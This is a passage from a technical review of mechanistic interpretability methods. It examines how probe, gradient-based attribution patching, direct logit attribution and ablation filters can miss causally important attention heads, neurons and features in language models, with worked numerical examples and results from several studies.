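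Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, compared probe accuracy with a filter that looks at the output. They asked models to answer maths problems without showing any working. For each head, they found the direction from its average activation on problems the model got wrong to its average on problems it got right. Such a direction exists for every head, so they needed a way to choose which heads to push. Their score is

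score = (effect of the push on the output logits) · (first-token frequencies in correct answers − those in incorrect answers)

In the main illustration, correct answers more often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. A head scores well if pushing it makes openings like "To" more likely. The score counts only the head's direct effect on the output, as does direct logit attribution, which other studies use as a filter.

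The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Heads pushed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Eight with the highest probe accuracy, from any layer | 23.6% |
| Eight random heads from the late layers | 41.1% |
| Eight with the highest output score, from the late layers | 45.0% |

The large drop therefore came from choosing heads by probe accuracy, which is how Dutta and colleagues applied inference-time intervention. Random heads changed almost nothing. (The paper's main results table gives the unsteered accuracy as 42.4 per cent.)

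But the 23.6 per cent probably makes the probe filter look worse than it is. A very weak push leaves the model almost unchanged, so the best strength should give at least about 41 per cent. Dutta and colleagues tried strengths from 8 to 32 and reported the best result, which suggests that even the weakest was too strong for these heads. The probe-selected heads could also come from any layer, while the other two sets came from a narrow band near the output. A fairer test would choose heads by probe accuracy within that band and match the total size of the push. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, pushing the probe-selected heads did raise Llama's accuracy, from 66.8 to 73.8 per cent, though pushing those chosen by output score raised it to 83.7.

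The comparison with random heads is cleaner because both sets came from the same layers. The heads chosen by output score did better than the random heads by 3.9 points, or about 20 of the 500 problems.

The output score also produces false negatives. It is close to zero for roughly the first two-thirds of the network, where a head's contribution must pass through many later layers. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't reliably compare heads at different depths. The score also selects for heads with a particular role. The steered model tends to begin with "To" and then work through the problem, so the chosen heads may start the written solution without doing any of the mathematics.

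### The layer-choice dilemma

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a further problem with choosing a layer. It investigates whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused that answer. Each prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a statement that an expert chose a particular wrong option. The statement raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

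Eftekharizadeh looked for the layer where a linear method best recovered which option the expert had named. This was layer 2 or 3 in every model, where the method explained 94 to 97 per cent of the relevant variation on test data. Yet erasing or replacing this information had at most 0.28 per cent of the effect on the explanation that changing the option in the prompt had. A direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that small effect.

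An early layer holds the words of the prompt in nearly their original form, so choosing the layer where a probe works best tends to favour early layers, whether or not the model later uses those words there. Jain, Yost and Abdullah's sycophancy study also found a gap between the layer where the behaviour was easiest to separate and the layer where interventions had the most effect. The alternative is to choose the layer where an intervention has the largest effect, but using the same measurement to test that choice would be circular analysis and would bias the result. Eftekharizadeh leaves this alternative to future work.

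Measuring the chosen layer's effect again on fresh prompts solves part of the problem. In a fourth model from Eftekharizadeh's study, for example, erasing the information about the expert had an effect of +0.0018 on the selection data, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

A probe saves little work in choosing a layer to intervene on, since there are few enough layers to test them all, and the layer where the probe succeeds may be the wrong one. Probes are more useful for choosing among thousands of heads or millions of features.

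Using fresh prompts doesn't remove every bias in the choice of layer. Some layers are sensitive to any disturbance, so editing them will have large effects on both sets of prompts. Ranking layers by how much the real direction's effect exceeds a scrambled direction's effect would reduce this problem, provided the edits are similar in size. In Eftekharizadeh's fourth model, replacing the information passed the study's formal test, but the real edits were about 3 times as large as one kind of control edit and about 12 times as large as the other.

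A more demanding test uses a different kind of material from that used to develop the method. For places, Sakata and colleagues developed their method on examples from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on examples from Asia and Africa. They chose its settings by averaging decoding accuracy and intervention success on development data.

Held-out data also can't reveal an effect at a layer the researcher never tested. If a researcher chooses layer 3 based on a probe but the model uses the information in layer 20, repeating the experiment at layer 3 on new prompts will only confirm that intervening there has no effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the explanations' use of the expert's opinion is "not established", since the opinion could affect them through a part of the model that the experiments didn't test.

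## How do gradient scores miss components?

Unlike attention, activation and probe scores, a gradient score takes into account what later layers do with a component's output. It measures how the model's answer would respond to a tiny change in the component, then scales that response up proportionally to estimate the effect of a full patch. Of the common filters, it is the closest to the causal test, but it misses components when a large change has a different kind of effect from a tiny one.

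### The first-order estimate

Take one component in the Barcelona prompt and hold the rest of the prompt fixed. Let *M*(*a*) be the measure of the behaviour as a function of the component's activation *a*, and let *δ* be the change that patching would make to that activation. A Taylor expansion gives

*M*(*a* + *δ*) = *M*(*a*) + *M*′(*a*) *δ* + ½ *M*″(*a*) *δ*² + higher-order terms

Activation patching measures *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) exactly. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

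estimate(*n*) = (Beijing value of *n* − Barcelona value of *n*) · (gradient of *L* with respect to *n* on the Barcelona run)

If the activation is a vector, the dot means the sum of the products of matching entries. In the earlier example of units A and B, where the unit with the smaller activation mattered more, the gradient would supply the missing information about how much the output changes for a given change in each activation. If the output were linear in each activation, the estimate would be exact.

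Patching has to rerun the model for every component because each patch changes what happens downstream. Gradient scores need only one backward pass, which starts from the single number *L* and applies the chain rule layer by layer, using each layer's derivatives to compute those of the layer before. This gives the derivative of *L* with respect to every activation in the model. Two forward passes supply the activations on both prompts, and one multiplication per activation then gives all the estimates.

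Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimated effect for each pair of prompts before averaging over pairs. Otherwise a component with an effect of +1 on one pair and −1 on another would score zero. Their causal measure averages the signed effects, so this component would reach the shortlist and then fail the causal test, which is a less serious mistake than leaving an important component off the shortlist.

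### Saturation

An attention head compares a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each position it could read from, the key. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of its match score, apart from a constant shift. Suppose a patch lowers the sigmoid's input from 6 to −2:

true change = sigmoid(−2) − sigmoid(6) = 0.119 − 0.998 ≈ −0.88

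gradient estimate = slope at 6 × change in input = 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02

The curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient estimate is about 45 times too small. The patch would almost entirely stop the head from attending to that position, yet the key's score would be close to zero.

The error depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. If the input moves from −2 to 6 instead, the slope at the start is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, close to the true 0.88. So a gradient from the Beijing run, which estimates the effect of denoising, could detect this key. But if the input moved from 6 to −6, the slope would be close to zero at both ends, and either gradient would give an estimate of about 0.03 for a change of 0.995.

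Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt. To reduce these errors, they recompute the softmax exactly and use a gradient only for the later steps. For a query, they combine the Beijing query with the Barcelona keys, calculate the resulting attention weights, and multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of *L* with respect to the weights. In the example, this would use the true change of −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, and it removed most of the false negatives among attention components on that prompt.

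### Cancellation

The second failure affects components whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Say a neuron has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of 0.05, which can be a lot for one neuron. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimate becomes

1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025

A 5 per cent error in one part has made the total 20 times too small. The same error in the opposite direction would give 0.0975, about twice the true effect, and the neuron would stay on the shortlist. Cancellation therefore hides a component only when the error pushes the total towards zero.

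To repair this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's attention and MLP modules. They average the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the network has 12 layers and the neuron's indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives zero, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.0025 as before. The formula divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 to allow for the zero:

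(1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.0025) / 11 ≈ 0.093

This estimate is nearly twice the true effect, but the neuron is back near the top of the list, and the causal test will correct the estimate.

The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that cancellation causes these misses. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that had been the largest false negatives, all of which this repair recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect effect must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so the ratio can't show whether two indirect routes may have cancelled each other.

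The repair needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. It helps less when a study averages over many prompt pairs, because effects that nearly cancel on one pair often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using both repairs, which they call AtP\*, for a single prompt pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

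### How good is the plain version?

Even without repairs, attribution patching clearly did better than every other approximation Kramár and colleagues tried, and the repairs improved it further. The researchers counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One alternative patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. Others patch components in blocks and then search the blocks with the largest effects.

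The filter was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text snippets, where patching disturbs much more than one piece of information. It also needed fewer passes when the goal was to find 90 per cent of the top components instead of all of them, so most of the difficulty came from a small minority of components. The evidence for this filter is better than for most, because the researchers measured the true effects of the components it ranked low. But the evidence covers only one family of models and a handful of prompt sets, because measuring every effect takes so much computation.

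Attribution patching can be accurate in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching's estimates with measured effects in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the two had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, one type of perturbation had a negative effect when patched, but the method gave it the largest positive estimate of any type. The wrong sign wouldn't affect a filter based on absolute values, but the estimates in π0.5 also increasingly understated the effects in later layers, which is a more serious problem for a filter.

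### Adding the second-order term

Saturation and cancellation both involve the terms that attribution patching leaves out of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the largest of these terms back:

corrected estimate = *M*′(*a*) *δ* + ½ *M*″(*a*) *δ*²

For a vector, *M*″ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that is usually too large to compute in full. The correction requires only the product of this matrix with *δ*, which a second backward pass through the gradient calculation provides.

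If *δ* is large, a single correction can miss or overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into *K* equal steps and compute both terms afresh at the start of each. Integrated gradients, an older method, uses only first derivatives but averages them along the path from the old activation to the new one:

integrated-gradients estimate = *δ* · (average gradient between *a* and *a* + *δ*)

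With enough points on the path, this equals the true effect. Both methods can be tried on the saturated sigmoid, whose input fell from 6 to −2:

| Method | Estimated fall in the output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | 0.02 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.10 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.92 |
| Average gradient at four points (5, 3, 1 and −1) | 0.89 |
| True fall | 0.88 |

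A single second-order step still gives an estimate that is far too small, because the curve bends very little at 6. Methods that sample the steep part of the curve give estimates close to the true value.

Zhang and Wang tested the methods on real models by comparing estimated and true effects for the five components with the largest true effects. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

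| Model and task | Plain gradient | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, naming | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, naming | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The five-step version reduced the error in every row, but most of the error remained on factual prompts. In Pythia-410M, a single step doubled the error because the patch was too large for the approximation.

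Integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, but in the Pythia row its error was 17.3 per cent with 10 points and 18.5 per cent with 35. Curvature along the path is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining error. The estimate and the causal test may measure slightly different things, or the calculation may have a numerical problem.

### Does the error come from the component or from later layers?

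Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in gradient scores comes from how later layers respond to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They found that the curvature of the whole path from a neuron to the output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent.

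This makes sense for attention heads, because the researchers patch a head's output, which has no nonlinearity of its own, so any curvature has to come from later in the network. For neurons, however, other results in the same paper imply that most of the error in estimates made from a neuron's input comes from the neuron's own activation function. A researcher can patch a neuron before or after this function, and the true effect is the same, because setting the input also fixes the output. But in Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4 per cent for estimates from the neuron's input and 6.2 per cent for estimates from its output.

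The failed local correction doesn't contradict this. As printed, its formula uses the curvature of the activation function but doesn't multiply it by how strongly the neuron's output affects the answer. That omission alone could make the correction far too large or too small. Researchers should compute a neuron's score from its output, as Kramár and colleagues do.

The result also doesn't undermine the softmax repair, which is for queries and keys, because these feed directly into a nonlinearity and Zhang and Wang tested head outputs and neurons. They report that AtP\* reduced the error for Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, compared with 1.0 for the second-order correction. But they wrote their own version of AtP\* and may not have tested the original method. They describe its second repair as suppressing gradients where a component's activation region changes, whereas Kramár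 and colleagues block each layer in turn.

### Which estimates should a researcher distrust?

The second-order term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define

reliability score = |½ *M*″(*a*) *δ*²| / |*M*′(*a*) *δ*|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. For the saturated sigmoid, the score is about 4, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. They tested whether the score could detect errors of more than 50 per cent, using 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M. The threshold flagged 40 per cent of all estimates, including 89 per cent of those with errors that large. Only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by more than half, and about 3 per cent of the unflagged ones were too.

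On a standard measure of detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the gradient score reached 0.70 overall. When the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, it exceeded 0.97 in every model. Those components matter least to someone looking for large effects, but a researcher can't exclude them in advance because their true effects are unknown.

The score also measures curvature only at the starting point. At an input of 0, a sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 and no curvature, so the score is zero. If the input then rises to 8, the gradient estimate of the change in output is 2.0, but the true change is about 0.5. In a deeper network, the score could miss an underestimate for the same reason.

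Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with plain gradients, computing the reliability score, and correcting only the components it flags. But the score's numerator is the one-step correction, so computing the score for every component also produces that correction for every component. Flagging therefore saves work only if the next step is the five-step correction or a direct patch.

### The head that dropped from 7th to 27th

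A gradient score that underestimates a head's effect can keep that head off a shortlist. Zhang and Wang patched all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 50 naming prompts and compared the results with the gradient estimates. One of these heads, L4H11, detects repeated tokens, which in this task helps the model work out which name appears twice.

| | Effect of L4H11 | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
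| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 27 |
| One-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

A researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by gradient score would have missed the seventh most important head. Its reliability score of 1.32 would have triggered the warning. The correction recovered less than half of the effect that the gradient score missed, but that was enough to put the head in the top 20.

Plain attribution patching found 19 of the true top 20 heads, missing only L4H11. Extending the shortlist by seven heads would have included L4H11, and the causal test would then have measured its real effect. For this task, seven extra patches would work as well as the second-order correction and require much less mathematics.

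Recall was lower on other tasks. In GPT-2 on the task about the order of years, the top 20 by gradient score included 49 per cent of the true top 20, and the five-step correction raised this only to 54 per cent. On factual prompts, the overlap between the estimated and true top ten was 40 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent in Pythia-410M. Many of the missed heads may have small effects, since heads outside the top few often differ very little. Still, the 95 per cent recall on the naming task is not a safe estimate for other tasks.

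### When a better estimate takes more work than the test

A filter is worth using only if it takes less computation than testing everything, and integrated gradients can take more. To isolate each head's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang would have to run 10 backward passes for each of 1,024 heads, or 10,240 per prompt. They estimate that this would take 25 days per task on one graphics processor. Patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt and measures each effect exactly.

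A faster version moves all the components along their paths together, so ten passes are enough for the whole model. Each component's gradient then reflects changes in the others too, so the method no longer estimates the effect of patching one component alone. It can still be useful for finding a set of components that work together.

The second-order correction raises the same issue. Zhang and Wang report that correcting all components in Pythia-410M takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. They describe this fast calculation as one product for all components, from which they read each component's share. By the usual rules for such products, each share would include interactions with the other components. Correcting each component in isolation would need separate passes, and it would then be simpler to patch the component.

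### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the single backward pass but change how it is computed. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that distributes a model's output back over its inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as a replacement model with the same forward pass as the original but a different backward pass.

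RelP's main change is to treat parts of each nonlinear operation as constants. The GELU activation function, for example, multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. At an input of −0.75, GELU is at the bottom of a shallow dip, so its slope is almost zero. Raising the input to 0 increases the output by 0.17, but the gradient estimate is 0.001. RelP holds Φ at its current value, 0.227, so its estimate is 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.17, which is correct. The rule is exact only when the new input is zero. If the input rose to 2, the output would increase by 2.12, but RelP's estimate would be 0.62.

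Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared ordinary gradients and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of naming prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. One badly estimated layer can greatly lower a correlation, and in GPT-2 small the gradient was least reliable in the first MLP, so the low figure may exaggerate the error in most of the gradient estimates. Whole MLP layers are also few enough to patch directly. RelP is more useful for SAE features, where it found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using one backward pass instead of ten.

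The gains were smaller for attention outputs. One of RelP's rules holds the attention weights fixed, which may cause RelP to miss some components. A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where a later head attends. If the backward pass ignores changes in attention, the previous-token head's score leaves out that contribution.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, by Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), treats attention in almost the opposite way. Its method, GIM, is meant for cases where several positions hold the same information. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions, both with the value 1, and ignores a third with the value 0. The output is 1. If a researcher removes the first match score, softmax moves all the attention to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing both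 scores would change the output to 0.

The gradient for each score is zero here, which correctly estimates the effect of removing that score alone. GIM is designed to estimate the effect of removing the scores together. During the backward pass, it recomputes softmax as if the attention were more evenly spread, which keeps the gradients from vanishing. It also holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation fixed and corrects for double counting when two multiplied quantities depend on the same input. If *x* is 3, the product 4*x* × 5*x* is 180. Setting *x* to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so GIM halves it.

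Whether GIM improves a shortlist depends on what the shortlist is for. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps a model's highest-scoring connections, patches the rest, and measures how well the behaviour survives. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 1.56 for the better version of integrated gradients. But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of single heads, it did significantly worse than ordinary gradients on 12 of 13 tasks. A method that estimates single-head effects is therefore a better choice for a researcher who plans to patch heads one at a time. GIM suits a search for groups, though it assumes that all the interacting scores change together, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

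### Learning from a few exact measurements

A researcher can also measure the gradient's errors on some components and look for a pattern. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. The paper's method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components from every level of the gradient ranking and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

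With 256 patches per layer, this lowered the average error for Gemma-2-9B's neurons by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same time to patch more of the top neurons. The sample has to include low-ranked components, because the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks when the researchers took the median error from the top-ranked components alone.

This corrects a bias that the components share but does little to reduce false negatives. Adding the same number to every estimate doesn't change their order, except when positive and negative estimates are ranked together by absolute size. A component with an unusually large error of its own, like the head L4H11, would stay near its old rank. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction mainly improves the estimated sizes.

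A second version of Guided-AP learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts, so it could in principle correct the score of a component that the gradient always underestimates. It reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual prompts, but increased it by 52 per cent on the naming task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to selection bias. The method patches the heads with the largest gradient estimates on each earlier prompt, so it estimates a head's error mainly from prompts where the gradient estimate happened to be high. On the factual task, it measured only 13 to 18 per cent of heads and left the others uncorrected. A head with a consistently low gradient score would never be measured, so its error would remain unknown. Choosing the heads to patch at random on the earlier prompts would avoid this, but many of the measurements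 would be of heads that do nothing.

### Learning the ranking itself

The most recent of these methods, from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), trains a score for each component. The scores start at zero, and the method repeats three steps thousands of times. First, it picks a random number *k* and converts the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*. Next, it runs the model with each component set to a blend of its ordinary value and its value from another prompt, in proportions set by the mask. Finally, it adjusts the scores by gradient descent to raise those of the components that most help preserve the answer.

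Arora and colleagues prove that after a single training step, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients. Further training improves the scores by testing the current ranking and changing it where the behaviour gets worse. The method therefore addresses two errors, relying on the slope at one point and treating components as if they acted alone. It scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

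The benchmark gives high scores to sets of components that make the model prefer the right answer, which is close to what the training optimises. A high benchmark score doesn't mean that every causally important component is near the top of the ranking. A head that suppresses the right answer should end up near the bottom, even though patching it could have a large effect, so a researcher looking for all the important heads would have to test both ends. If two heads can do the same job, keeping one may be enough to preserve the answer, in which case the training would do little to move the other up the ranking.

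## What is missed when components work through others or back each other up?

Direct logit attribution takes even less computation than a gradient score, because a single forward pass gives a score for every component. But it counts only what a component writes directly to the output, so it misses components that act through later ones. Ablation and patching also count these indirect effects, but researchers who test one component at a time can still miss components that back each other up.

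### Scoring what a component writes to the output

A model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position. It rescales this vector to a standard size and compares it with a stored direction for each token in the vocabulary. A component's direct effect on a token's logit is therefore

direct effect = (*w* · *c*) / *s*

Here *c* is what the component writes at the last position, *w* is the direction for the token, and *s* is the number the rescaling divides by. A component's output can be essential and still score zero if it is at right angles to *w* and a later head turns it into the answer. Components at earlier positions always score zero, so the previous-token head in the induction example scores zero even though it marks "river" as the token after "lamp".

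In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used this filter to study how Chinchilla 70B picks a letter in exam questions with four options, A to D. For each component, they subtracted the average effect on all four letters from the direct effect on the right letter. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect. The researchers then patched each of the 45 to measure its total effect.

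Direct and total effects agreed only loosely, and one head, L24H18, had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. To find out why, Lieberum's team patched its output into only the queries of certain later heads. L24H18 reads the text of the right answer and brings that information to the last position. The later heads use it to select which of the four letters to attend to, then copy that letter to the output. Direct logit attribution assigns the result to the later heads.

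L24H18 made the shortlist, so it wasn't a false negative, but two other heads that read the text of the right answer, L19H51 and L26H20, probably were. The researchers found these two only when they searched for inputs to the letter-copying heads. Among the shortlisted heads, only L24H18 and L28H23 read much from the answer texts. The letter-copying heads also depend on MLPs that write each letter's identity at the letter's own position, where the direct effect is zero by definition.

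Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy, but this could have happened even if the filter had missed every stage of the computation before the last. This was a denoising test, and if a researcher supplies the right output for the last stage, the earlier stages no longer matter. Lieberum and colleagues point out that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components that separates what comes before it from what comes after.

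### Opposite rankings in reward models

A reward model gives each response a single quality score, which developers use to train language models. The score is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, so direct attribution works the same way, with the reward's weights replacing a token's direction. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared this filter with activation patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The components were whole attention and MLP modules, 64 in each model. Each test used two responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred.

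For one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, these were Skywork's top three modules by each method, with effects in units of reward and layers numbered from 0 to 31:

| Rank | Direct attribution | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP in layer 31 (5.60) | MLP in layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP in layer 30 (1.90) | MLP in layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP in layer 29 (0.91) | Attention in layer 0 (6.09) |

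The rank correlations between the two methods were also poor:

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On these figures, a researcher who shortlisted modules by direct attribution would have done no better than by choosing at random. But each correlation comes from one pair of responses, so the comparison uses only three pairs per model. Nadaf used about 695 pairs per model to find the layers where each model's preference forms. Patching all 64 modules took around 30 minutes per pair, so using every pair would have taken about two weeks for each model.

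Much of the disagreement may also come from Nadaf's comparison method. The attribution score is computed only at the last token, while each patch replaces a module's output at every token. Early layers mostly process the words of the response, at positions the score doesn't cover. The largest patching effect, a reward change of 30.31, is also suspicious. If a patch only made the model treat one response like the other, the reward should change by roughly the difference between their rewards, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness. The much larger change suggests that combining one response's words with the other's first MLP output disrupted the model.

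Nadaf attributes the near-zero patching effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel routes making up for the loss. That explanation can't be right for the MLP in layer 31, because there is no later module to compensate. This MLP may add a similar amount to both rewards, so that swapping its output between responses would change little. A fairer comparison would patch only the last token and use many more pairs.

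### Steps whose influence doesn't reach the output

Patching reveals a head like L24H18 because changing it changes the answer. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that even patching misses some steps in a computation. He borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a network, component A can likewise strongly affect B, and B the output, while changing A barely affects the output.

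Mueller shows what this can hide in Pythia-70M. Earlier researchers had found a circuit of SAE features that continues numbered lists. It included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature, so the circuit didn't explain what activated it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of on the model's output. He found features for particular numbers, which feed features for sequences of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences.

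Searching this way produces much larger circuits, and some of the additions may be incidental. Mueller also found features for numbers inside citations, perhaps only because his examples contained many citations. He recommends keeping some of these local steps when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise, but says testing against the output may be enough if the aim is only to edit or prune the model.

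### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation can also make a component look unimportant because the rest of the network compensates for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on another prompt, and measured every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer before and after each ablation.

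"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less harm than its direct effect implied. The researchers had expected at least that much harm, because the loss might also disrupt later layers. When they ablated the attention module in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more. They named this effect after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less after the ablation.

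In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so ablating an attention module that adds 1 logit to the answer would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3. The compensation also grew with the size of the loss. In layer 23, the ablated module's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in how much later modules compensated. Ablation therefore understates how much a module's effect varies between prompts.

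Whether 0.3 is wrong depends on which reaction produced it. If another attention module compensates only after the ablation, the first one supplies 1 logit in normal operation, and the test understates its role. If instead a late MLP always removes 70 per cent of whatever the module adds, the answer gains only 0.3 even in the intact model, and the test is right. This kind of cancellation can also mislead gradient scores. The ablation gives the same result either way, so a researcher has to look at how later components respond to tell the two cases apart.

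Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as the part of the expected drop in the answer's logit that doesn't happen when a head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablation sometimes improved the prediction.

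Part of this has nothing to do with other components taking over. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final rescaling then enlarges everything that is left. If *r* is the old scale divided by the new one,

change in logit = (*r* − 1) × original logit + *r* × change in the head's direct effect

If an answer has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the scale shrinks enough to make *r* equal 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent difference in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling accounts for 30 per cent of self-repair. They suggest holding the scale fixed during ablations, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros, since that changes the scale most.

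Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones look important. That is reasonable for the largest effects. With a threshold of 0.1 logits, a head with a direct effect of 1 would still pass after losing 70 per cent of it, but a head with a direct effect of 0.3 would not. Rushing and Nanda accept that borderline components may fall on the wrong side of the threshold. They also found a head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, with a substantial direct effect but no clear relationship between that effect and the result of ablation. Direct logit attribution would put such a head on the shortlist, and the causal test might then wrongly reject it.

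### OR, AND and ADDER gates

Backup is one case of a more general problem, which is that the effect of changing a component depends on the state of the others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three simple ways in which components can combine, and they name two of them after logic gates. Two heads, A1 and A2, feed a third component. Each head is either clean, with its activation from the original prompt, or corrupted. The table gives the third component's output:

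| A1 | A2 | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and corrupts one head, so it finds both heads of the AND gate and neither head of the OR gate. Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one head, so it finds both heads of the OR gate and neither head of the AND gate. Noising and denoising both find both heads of the ADDER gate, because its output always changes, by 1 for A1 and 1.5 for A2.

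A gradient score can miss the same components. In Chen's toy network, the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where *x* is the sum of the two heads' outputs. When both heads are clean, *x* is 2 and the function is flat, so both gradients are zero. A gradient from the corrupted run, where *x* is 0, would detect both heads but would miss those in an AND gate.

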